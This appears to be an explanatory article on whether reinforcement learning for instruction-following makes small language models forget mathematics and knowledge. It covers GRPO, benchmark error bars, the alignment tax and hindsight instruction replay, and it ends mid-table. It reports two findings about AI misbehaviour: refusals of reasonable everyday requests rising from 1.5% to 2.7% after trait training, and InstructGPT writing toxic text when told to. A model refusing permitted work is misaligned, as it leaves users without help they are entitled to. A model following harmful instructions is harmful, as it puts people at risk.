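# Reinforcement learning on instruction-following data: what happens to reasoning ability, and why small language models forget

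## What is trained, what is tested, and how to read a change in score

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of text to produce a base model, then train it further to answer requests, which produces an instruct model. This second stage, called post-training, often includes teaching the model to obey explicit requirements about the form of an answer, such as its length, its layout, or the words it must contain or avoid. Software built on language models depends on this, because a program that expects JSON (a strict data format) breaks when it receives prose.

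Small language models, here those with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), are cheap enough for university groups to retrain, and nearly all experiments on the side effects of such training use them. The side effect discussed here is forgetting, where a model that improves at obeying constraints may get worse at mathematics, science questions or general knowledge, even though the training did not cover them. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of such losses back to work on early neural networks in 1989. In language models the loss is also called the "alignment tax", the capability a developer gives up for better behaviour. The evidence for or against forgetting consists almost entirely of test scores before and after training, and many of the reported changes are small.

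### Constraints and rewards

*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) treats an instruction as a task description plus constraints $c_1, \dots, c_n$. Hard constraints are those a short program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Soft constraints depend on meaning or style, so the experimenters usually ask a second language model to judge, yes or no, whether a response meets them.

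Suppose a user wants an advertisement for a second-hand bicycle in at most 60 words, containing the word "gears", in a cheerful tone. The model writes 52 words, mentions the gears, and sounds like a parts catalogue. It has met two constraints of three. Writing $I_i$ for 1 if the answer meets constraint $i$ and 0 if it does not, there are two obvious ways to turn this into a reward:

$$r_{\text{all}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} I_i = 1 \times 1 \times 0 = 0, \qquad r_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i = \frac{1+1+0}{3} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

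The all-or-nothing reward matches what the user wanted, but a small model given five or more constraints may almost never satisfy them all, in which case nearly every answer scores zero. The averaged reward gives partial credit, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it is ambiguous. A cheerful 52-word advertisement that never mentions gears also scores 2/3, so two different failures get the same score. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) uses a relative of the averaged reward, a weighted sum over the constraints. None of these formulas measures whether the advertisement is accurate or any good, except where the constraints cover it.

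### Two ways to train

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects example answers from people or another model and trains the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and an automatic check scores them. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR for the final stage of its training recipe. The word "verifiable" strictly applies only to hard constraints, but the procedure is the same when a judge model scores soft ones.

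Chen and colleagues set the two objectives side by side. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. SFT minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, here over answers drawn from $q$, the distribution that the example answers come from. With one example per prompt, this is simply minus the log-probability of that example. Training pushes up every token in it, however unlikely the model was to write it unprompted. RLVR instead maximises

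$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta; x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters before training began.

The expectation in the first term is over answers sampled from $\pi_\theta$, the current model. These answers are on-policy ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model). Answers from a different model, or from an earlier version of the same one, are off-policy. On-policy training can only raise or lower the probability of answers that the model already produces with some frequency, whereas SFT can train the model on text very different from anything it would write. This gives some reason to expect milder side effects from RLVR, though the objective alone does not guarantee this.

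### One step of GRPO

Most of the experiments optimise this objective with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), or with a close relative. A step begins with a prompt, for which the current model samples a group of $G$ answers. Chen and colleagues sample 5, Pyatkin and colleagues 16, and the original work 64. The checker assigns each answer a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm converts rewards into advantages by comparing each answer with the rest of its group:

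$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Four answers to the bicycle prompt might meet three, two, two and one of the three constraints. Under the averaged reward they score 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, with mean 2/3 and standard deviation 0.24, giving advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Under the all-or-nothing reward they score 1, 0, 0 and 0, giving advantages of +1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the others. The two answers that missed one constraint are then penalised as much as the one that missed two. If no answer in the group meets all three constraints, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal from that prompt.

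The update then raises the probability of each token in the answers with positive advantage and lowers it in those with negative advantage. All tokens in an answer share that answer's advantage. Writing $\rho_t$ for the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the model sampled it, the quantity to maximise, averaged over tokens and answers, is

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big).$$

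The clip removes any benefit from changing a token's probability by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the rewarded direction before the model samples again. This limits each step, but many small steps can still add up to a large change in the model.

The KL penalty acts on that total distance. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_0}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

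The distance between the trained model and the starting model is zero when the two agree exactly, and it grows as the trained model gives more probability to answers that the starting model rated unlikely. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this distance counts against the reward. Its value varies widely between experiments: 0.05 for Chen and colleagues, 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.0001 for Zhang and colleagues, and zero in the runs that Pyatkin and colleagues started from base models. The penalty covers only the training prompts, so a model could in principle stay close to its starting point on requests for advertisements and still drift on algebra. Whether the distance predicts forgetting has to be tested by experiment.

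### The tests

Two benchmarks measure the trained skill. One is IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). It has 541 prompts built from 25 types of hard constraint, such as "no commas" or "at least 25 sentences", with a program to check each type. The same answers get four scores, because prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy each have a strict and a loose version. Prompt-level accuracy counts a prompt only if the answer meets all its constraints, while instruction-level accuracy counts each constraint separately. The strict version checks the answer as written. The loose version also accepts an answer that passes after the checker removes bold and italic marks, the first line (such as "Sure, here it is:") or the last line. GPT-4's four scores in 2023 ranged from 76.9% to 85.4%, so the "IFEval" scores in two papers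 may not measure the same thing.

Pyatkin and colleagues created IFBench because many models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 instruction types. They wrote 58 new types, such as using twice as many declarative sentences as questions, and attached them to 300 prompts (Zhang and colleagues count 294). Improvement on IFBench is better evidence of a general skill than improvement on IFEval alone, which may only mean that the model has learned those 25 types.

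The remaining benchmarks are out-of-domain because they test abilities absent from the instruction data. The easier mathematics benchmark is GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues designed it so that a bright middle-school pupil could solve every problem (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). The test set has 1,319 problems, according to *Skywork-Math* (2024). The answers are whole numbers, so a program can extract them from a worked solution fairly easily.

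*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, covering seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 of these problems. Scoring is more complicated because answers can include fractions and radicals. The procedure in *Min-k Sampling* (2026) is typical. The prompt tells the model to end with a fixed phrase followed by its answer. A pattern-matching rule extracts whatever follows the phrase, and another routine rewrites equivalent expressions in one standard form. The program then compares the result with the reference answer as text and, if the text doesn't match, as a decimal number, so that 0.50 matches 0.5.

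GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts got 34% right after spending an average of more than half an hour with access to the open web, and people who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%. Random guessing would score about 25%. Some papers use only the 198 hardest questions, called GPQA Diamond.

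Two related tests measure general knowledge. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 14,079 four-option test questions across 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In the original procedure, the scoring program picks whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the next token, so the model writes no solution. Later experimenters often let the model reason in writing first and then search the text for a letter, so the score also depends on whether the model follows the answer format. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder successor with 12,032 questions in 14 fields and up to ten options each. Its scoring program looks for "answer is (X)", then tries a second pattern, and picks an option at random if both fail.

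Chen and colleagues summarise such results in two numbers. The gain is the rise in accuracy on the trained task. The drop is the average fall in accuracy on tasks outside training, so a negative drop means that those scores rose on average. Because the drop is an average, a three-point loss in mathematics and a three-point rise in general knowledge cancel to zero.

### How large a change has to be

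A benchmark is a sample. Another 500 competition problems of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to estimate how different. If a model gets a fraction $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and for the difference between two scores it is

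$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side.

A one-point rise on MATH-500 is a net gain of five correct answers. For models scoring near 75%, the standard error is 1.9 points for each score and 2.7 for the difference, so the 95% interval for the change runs from −4.4 to +6.4 points. The result is compatible with a moderate loss, a moderate improvement or no change. A two-point fall on MMLU-Pro is a net loss of about 240 correct answers. Near 70% accuracy, the standard error of the difference is 0.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from −3.2 to −0.8 points and excludes zero. The table gives the smallest difference on each test whose 95% interval excludes zero when both models score around 50%.

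| Benchmark | Ability | Questions | Difference needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | science | 198 | 9.8 |
| IFBench | constraints | 300 | 8.0 |
| GPQA | science | 448 | 6.5 |
| MATH-500 | mathematics | 500 | 6.2 |
| IFEval | constraints | 541 | 6.0 |
| GSM8K | mathematics | 1,319 | 3.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning | 12,032 | 1.3 |
| MMLU | knowledge | 14,079 | 1.2 |

These thresholds are somewhat too strict for a before-and-after comparison, because both models answer the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard. Miller recommends working with the difference on each question, which gives

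$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A, s_B)},$$

where the last factor is the correlation between the two models' scores, question by question. In the MATH-500 example, a correlation of 0.5 narrows the margin from 5.4 points to 3.8, and even a correlation of 0.9 leaves it at 1.7, still wider than the one-point change. Readers can rarely make this correction themselves, since it needs the scores on individual questions.

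Repeating the test also helps. Zhang and colleagues average five evaluations of each model, which reduces the noise from random sampling of answers but not the noise from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, sampling five answers per question cuts the variance of a score by a little over half, and no number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds.

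All of this concerns one finished model on one version of the test. Repeating the same training with a different random seed produces a different model. Measuring how much the models differ requires several training runs, however many questions the test has. Cobbe and colleagues, for example, plotted the mean and spread of three runs.

Scores also vary with prompt wording. When Wang and colleagues tried 24 prompt styles, scores moved by 4 to 5% on MMLU and about 2% on MMLU-Pro. A two-point fall on MMLU-Pro can therefore be well above the sampling threshold and still be no larger than the effect of rewording the prompt. Using the same prompt before and after training removes some of this variation, but not all, because training may change how the model responds to that prompt.

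Answer parsing is especially suspect here because instruction training changes how a model presents its answers, which parsers rely on. In *Skywork-Math*, different extraction rules changed accuracy on MATH by up to 5%. Suppose a model would score 56% on MMLU-Pro, but after training both search patterns miss 5% of its answers. Those answers are replaced with random choices, which are right about 11% of the time, so the score falls by 0.05 × (0.56 − 0.11), a little over two points, with no change in what the model knows. Conversely, a model that has become better at obeying "end with the final answer" may gain points in mathematics without solving any more problems.

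A real fall in correct answers can mean that the model has lost the ability or that the usual prompt no longer elicits it. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a little retraining revived forgotten abilities, and one in which a carefully chosen prompt was enough. Testing with a single fixed prompt doesn't show which has happened.

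## The alignment tax: where the worry came from

The worry that better-behaved models will be less capable predates the experiments that test it. The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the spread of the phrase "alignment tax" to Paul Christiano, both early writers on the risks of advanced AI. People now use the phrase in three senses, and evidence for one may not apply to another.

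In its broadest sense, the alignment tax is any disadvantage of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. The *alignment tax* reference entry on the online forum LessWrong includes extra developer time, extra computing power and lost performance. The tax ranges from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum where alignment removes all of the system's performance and the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divides the tax into lost performance, development effort and delay before release, and suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computation needed to make up for it. For example, if the aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, the tax is 100%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) still uses the phrase broadly, to cover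 both the complexity of a method and the ability a model loses because of it.

Most experimenters mean something narrower, a fall in benchmark scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it by subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests $D$, first for the pretrained model and then for the model after safety training. Other experimenters subtract from the score of an instruct model instead, which can give a different tax for the same final model.

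In its strongest sense, the alignment tax is a trade-off that no method can avoid. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it this way, stating that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". Falling scores under one method cannot establish this, because the claim covers every possible method. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, interprets the evidence as a reason to measure safety and usefulness together, without assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

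### Falling scores in InstructGPT

The best-known early measurements come from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how the base model GPT-3 was turned into an assistant called InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked several model answers to the same prompt. A reward model was trained to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and here it used the PPO algorithm, from which GRPO descends. Because the reward was a learned estimate of human preference rather than the automatic check used in constraint training, the results are only indirect evidence about constraint training.

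Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but scores on several public benchmarks fell. SQuADv2 contains questions about a paragraph, and DROP contains questions that require counting or comparing figures in a passage. Both use F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. The translation test uses BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most plausible continuation of a scene. For each model size, the table lists scores for GPT-3, GPT-3 after RLHF, and GPT-3 after RLHF with pretraining text mixed in, in that order. All the prompts included worked examples.

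| Test | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 58.9 → 48.1 → 58.3 | 62.3 → 52.3 → 63.8 | 69.8 → 52.0 → 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 25.4 → 21.6 → 23.9 | 30.1 → 27.1 → 29.4 | 35.3 → 27.8 → 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 31.4 → 21.7 → 27.7 | 35.5 → 30.0 → 33.6 | 39.9 → 26.6 → 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 55.0 → 53.0 → 55.9 | 67.7 → 67.1 → 69.4 | 79.1 → 75.9 → 82.0 |

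Plain RLHF lowered the largest model's scores by 17.8 points on SQuADv2, 13.3 on translation, 7.5 on DROP and 3.2 on HellaSwag. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so even the 3.2-point drop is well outside sampling error.

The remedy was to keep training on ordinary text during RLHF. In the notation used earlier, the objective became

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

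The first part is the reward with a KL penalty, measured from the supervised model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. The second is next-token prediction on passages $z$ from GPT-3's original training data, with weight $\gamma = 27.8$. Ouyang and colleagues used eight such passages for every answer the model wrote during RL, which doubled the training time. In the largest model, adding these passages recovered all of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation, and raised the HellaSwag score above where it started. Contractors liked the model's answers about as well as before.

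Raising the KL penalty did not work as a substitute for mixing in pretraining text. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues penalised divergence from GPT-3 itself and raised the coefficient to 2.0, a hundred times the default. The reward fell sharply, and scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the training prompts, here mostly customers' requests for writing and advice, while the pretraining text covers a far wider range. Later runs that mix maths problems into instruction training also use added data to cover what the prompts leave out.

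The fall in the table may partly reflect how answers were worded rather than lost ability. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". The reply "People aged 25 to 44" is correct, but its F1 is 0.75 because only three of its five words match the reference. A model trained to please human readers may well write more replies like this.

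The 175-billion-parameter model's scores after supervised fine-tuning alone fit this explanation. Without worked examples in the prompt, it scored 15.8 on DROP, against GPT-3's 27.5. With examples that showed the expected kind of answer, it scored 35.9 against 35.3, so it could evidently still do the task. The RLHF model also improved with examples but stayed 7.5 points below GPT-3, so answer style probably does not explain the whole loss. Adding pretraining updates raised the DROP score without examples only from 13.1 to 15.2.

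### Small models lose, large models gain

Anthropic got a different result in the same year. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to seven models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. It tested them on MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge (school science questions), OpenBookQA (more elementary science), Lambada (predicting the last word of a passage) and TriviaQA (recall of facts).

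The smaller models suffered what Bai and colleagues call "severe 'alignment taxes'". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on average when the prompt gave no worked examples, and stayed level when it did. TriviaQA was the one test on which the large models did not improve. Among models already fine-tuned on Python code, RLHF also lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones on HumanEval, a programming test, though a good prompt raised the largest code model's score slightly more than RLHF did. Bai and colleagues did not mix pretraining text into the RLHF training.

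Two features of the experiment weaken the case that forgetting is a small-model problem. Nearly all of the human feedback concerned answers written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model scored small models on text unlike the text it was trained on. Listing the multiple-choice options in the prompt also tended to help large models and hurt small ones, and Bai and colleagues warn that this makes the improvement with size look misleadingly sudden.

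On all four tests in the table above, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model lost more to plain RLHF than both smaller models did, so OpenAI's figures do not show the same trend either. On HellaSwag, which both studies used, OpenAI's largest model got worse while Anthropic's improved. Size alone clearly does not determine the result. The two companies used different data, prompts and training recipes, and nobody can tell from these papers alone which difference was responsible.

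The Anthropic result is especially hard to apply to models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Only two of its seven models fall in that range, at about 3 and 13 billion, and the change from loss to gain happens somewhere near or between those sizes. Bai and colleagues caution against extrapolating from small models to large ones, and the same caution applies to extrapolating from large models to small ones. A modern 3-billion-parameter model is also trained very differently from one of the same size in 2022.

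### More reward, more forgetting

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) soon showed how the tax develops during training in a small open model. The researchers fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, on conversations, then trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Their main method was rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model trains on the chosen answers before the next round. They measured the tax relative to the model already fine-tuned on conversations, so their figures exclude any loss from that first stage.

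As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension fell steadily. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell, so whether those tests showed a gain or a loss depended on when training stopped. An alignment tax therefore means little unless we also know how much alignment the model gained. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by measuring lost capability only once a model has reached a fixed safety target.

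Lin and colleagues compared many remedies, including early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, training only a small set of added parameters, and a penalty on changes to the model's output. All of them reduced forgetting, and all gave up some reward. The best trade-off came from a method that needs no further training. It averages the weights of the model before RLHF, $\theta_0$, with the weights after it, $\theta$:

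$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

At the same level of reward, the averaged model generally kept more of its other abilities than models trained with the alternatives. It also beat OpenAI's remedy, replaying pretraining text, on two of three benchmarks, even when there was four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed sample was too small, since it covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

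It is not obvious why averaging should work, since the midpoint between two networks could easily be worse than both. The explanation Lin and colleagues offer starts from a simplified classifier. Suppose each of two models relies on $n$ features of its input, $n_o$ of which they share, and each feature fails with probability $p$. If the models' tasks have the same set of possible answers, the average can draw on both sets of features, and a varied set is less likely to fail all at once. If the tasks have no answers in common, one model's features are useless for the other's task. Writing $a$ for $(1-p)\sqrt{n}$, averaging helps similar tasks more than unrelated ones by

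$$F_p\!\left(a\,\sqrt{\frac{2n}{n+n_o}}\right) - F_p(a),$$

where $F_p$ is a cumulative distribution function, so it never decreases as its argument grows. When the two models use exactly the same features, $n_o = n$, the square root equals 1 and the advantage vanishes. When they share none, it equals $\sqrt{2}$, as if the averaged model had twice as many features to rely on.

A language model is far more complicated than this classifier, but if the theory applies, averaging should help most in the early layers. These represent basic properties of words, which translation and polite conversation both need. Lin and colleagues tested this by dividing the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaging one block at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers raised both the reward and the scores on the other tasks. Giving each block its own averaging ratio improved the trade-off further.

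That result counts against an unavoidable trade-off, at least at the point where ordinary training stops, because a change to the weights improved both sides at once. But Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tax remained, and they leave open whether it has a theoretical lower limit. The gains on a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter chat model Zephyr-7B-β, were modest. Averaging by blocks raised its scores from 37.5 to 38.9 in reading comprehension, from 36.6 to 37.2 in translation and from 66.3 to 66.6 in common sense, and raised its win rate in a GPT-4 comparison of answers from 8.1% to 9.3%.

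The size of the loss also depends on the task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports on a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its scores on an extraction task stayed within 5 points of their starting values, its JSON output got slightly worse, and its performance on a routing task got much worse. An average over the three tasks would have hidden most of these differences. The scoring also accounted for measurement artefacts, which would otherwise have led to a false report of a collapse.

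### Alignment data in a modern training mix

More recent evidence from OpenAI points to no alignment tax under rather favourable conditions. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in twelve fields, such as health and law, to exercise fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. They replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits. They also trained a baseline model on the standard mix alone, using the same amount of computation. The model trained with the new data did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit, and its capability scores were no worse.

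| Test | Baseline | With 5% trait data | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 0.715 | 0.762 | +4.7 (+2.2 to +7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 0.662 | 0.710 | +4.8 (−1.1 to +10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.234 | 0.305 | +7.1 (+4.8 to +9.4) |
| Instruction following | 0.164 | 0.176 | +1.2 (−3.5 to +5.9) |

The mathematics result is compatible with no change, since its interval includes zero. The science result looks more certain, but GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. If each model had answered every question once, an unpaired comparison would have a margin of error of about 8.6 percentage points. The reported interval is much narrower, so the evaluation must have used repeated answers, compared the two models question by question, or both. Repeated answers alone would not reduce the uncertainty due to the choice of questions.

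Even if accurate, these numbers do not measure what happens when a developer trains a model on instructions alone. The other 95% of the mix still trained ordinary capabilities, so the model kept training on skills it might otherwise have lost, much as InstructGPT did with its pretraining text. A small model trained only on word limits and required keywords gets no such training. The comparison was also between two trained models, so it would not reveal any ability that both had lost relative to their common starting point.

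The share of refusals in everyday conversations, which the four benchmarks could not measure, rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusing a reasonable request is a loss of performance for the user, and Leike counts it as part of the alignment tax.

### Is obeying a word limit alignment?

These experiments mostly trained broad qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Constraint training is much narrower, so if training a model to keep to word limits makes it worse at math, that loss may not count as an alignment tax.

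Following the constraints in a prompt counts as alignment under OpenAI's 2022 definition. Ouyang and colleagues wanted models to act as users intend, and someone who asks for an answer in "2 paragraphs or less" has stated an intention plainly. Their contractors recorded whether each answer met the constraints in its prompt. InstructGPT's answers did so more often than GPT-3's, and the researchers presented this as a sign that the model was more reliable and easier to control. InstructGPT still did worse when a prompt contained several constraints, a weakness that later researchers tried to fix with constraint training.

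The case against starts from the fact that an obedient model isn't necessarily safe. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they usually follow an instruction even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping their 5% of conversations but rewarding general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the beneficial traits. The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten alignment and health tests, whereas the original reward had improved results on seven.

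The incentives are different too. The tax worried Ouyang and colleagues because it would encourage people to use unaligned but more capable models. Leike argues that in a competitive market even a 10% performance loss might be prohibitive. But customers already want valid JSON and answers of the right length, so developers have reason to train for them even if they don't care about safety. If that training makes a model worse at algebra, the developer has traded one useful skill for another.

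The second answer seems better where the concern is safety. A fall in mathematics scores after constraint training is a tax in the benchmark sense, and the same subtraction measures it, but "forgetting" is the more exact term. The fall is weak evidence about how much training for honesty or harmlessness would reduce a model's abilities.

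## Hindsight instruction replay: three small models tested on maths, science and general knowledge

A direct way to test whether constraint training weakens a small model's mathematics is to train it on constraints alone and compare its mathematics scores before and after. Zhang and colleagues did this in December 2025 with three instruct models: Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B (the number before the B is the size in billions of parameters). Their paper mainly introduces a training method, Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), and reports the test of other abilities in one small table. Seven of the table's nine scores changed by 1.4 points or less. The other two were for general knowledge, which rose by 2.8 points in one model and fell by 2.4 in another.

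### Training on failed answers

A small model that never meets all the constraints in a prompt learns nothing from an all-or-nothing reward. Zhang and colleagues keep that reward and change the instruction, rather than giving partial credit.

They adapted the idea from hindsight experience replay, a 2017 technique for reinforcement learning with rare rewards. A robot arm that pushes a puck to the wrong spot can still learn from the attempt if the algorithm treats that spot as the target. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* applied a similar idea to language models in 2023, relabelling instructions and then training the model on them with supervised learning. HiR uses the relabelled instructions in reinforcement learning and also trains on the original failures. A training step goes as follows.

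1. The model writes six answers to an instruction. Programs check the hard constraints, and a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judges each soft one, with orders to answer "no" for even a minor lapse.
2. The algorithm picks two of the failed answers. It looks for high entropy, which means that the model was spreading its probability over many possible next tokens as it wrote, and for a high share of constraints met. The balance shifts during training from the first criterion towards the second.
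3. For each chosen answer, the algorithm deletes the unmet constraints from the instruction. The answer satisfies everything that remains.
4. The model trains on the six original pairs of instruction and answer, with their original rewards, and on the two rewritten pairs, which count as successes.

Suppose the instruction asks for a bicycle advertisement that has at most 60 words, contains "gears", uses no commas, ends with a question and sounds cheerful. All six answers break at least one constraint, so they all score 0. One answer meets the first four constraints but isn't cheerful. HiR deletes the tone constraint and pairs the answer with the other four. Another answer is cheerful, short enough and contains "gears", but it uses commas and ends with a full stop. HiR deletes those two constraints and keeps the other three. Together with the six original pairs, this makes eight pairs, six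 with a reward of 0 and two with a reward of 1. Normalising the eight rewards together would give each success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure an advantage of −0.58, so the prompt now provides a training signal.

The catalogue answer appears in this batch twice, as a failure under the original instruction $q$ and as a success under the rewritten instruction $q'$. Zhang and colleagues show what follows from this by simplifying the objective, leaving out the clip and small differences between tokens:

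$$J_{\text{HiR}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha_1 \pi_\theta(y^w \mid q) - \beta_1 \pi_\theta(y^l \mid q) + \alpha_2 \pi_\theta(y^r \mid q') - \beta_2 \pi_\theta(y^r \mid q)\big].$$

Here $y^w$ is an answer that succeeded, $y^l$ one that failed, $y^r$ a failed answer chosen for replay, and all four coefficients are positive. The first two terms are ordinary reinforcement learning, which favours good answers over bad ones. The last two compare the probability of the same answer under two instructions that differ only in the deleted constraints. To raise one probability and lower the other, the model has to make its answer depend on those constraints.

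The replayed pairs are not strictly on-policy. The model wrote the catalogue answer in response to five constraints, and the training treats it as a response to four. This changes the ratio that GRPO uses to limit each update. For an ordinary token the ratio starts at exactly 1, because the model has not changed since it wrote the answer. For a replayed token the ratio is

$$\rho'_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid q', y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})},$$

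where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. It can differ from 1 before any training, since the two instructions differ. A drab word may become much more likely once the request for cheerfulness is gone, and if its ratio already exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, the clip removes that word from the update. Zhang and colleagues did find that HiR clips more tokens than plain reinforcement learning.

This still departs much less from on-policy training than SFT on another model's answers does. The model itself wrote the replayed answers a moment earlier, under a longer version of the same instruction, and the replayed pairs make up only a quarter of the batch. If on-policy data protect older abilities, HiR should keep most of that protection.

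### The data and the gains

Zhang and colleagues took instructions from four public collections, split each one into its separate constraints, and discarded those with fewer than five. That left 16,969 instructions with 76,456 hard constraints and 46,536 soft ones, or about seven constraints of either kind per instruction. One collection, Chatbot Arena, contains conversations with real users, so some of the requests may well involve mathematics or science. But the reward depends on the constraints, so a wrong sum doesn't lower it unless a constraint covers that sum.

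The table compares HiR with two alternatives on the same data. "Plain RL" gives each answer partial credit for the share of constraints it meets. "Random replay" is HiR with the two failed answers chosen at random. Each score is the percentage of prompts for which the answer met every constraint. Zhang and colleagues call this instruction-level accuracy, but it corresponds to prompt-level accuracy in IFEval.

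| Model | Test | Before | Plain RL | Random replay | HiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | IFEval | 71.2 | 79.1 | 79.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | IFBench | 23.8 | 26.6 | 28.2 | 30.4 |
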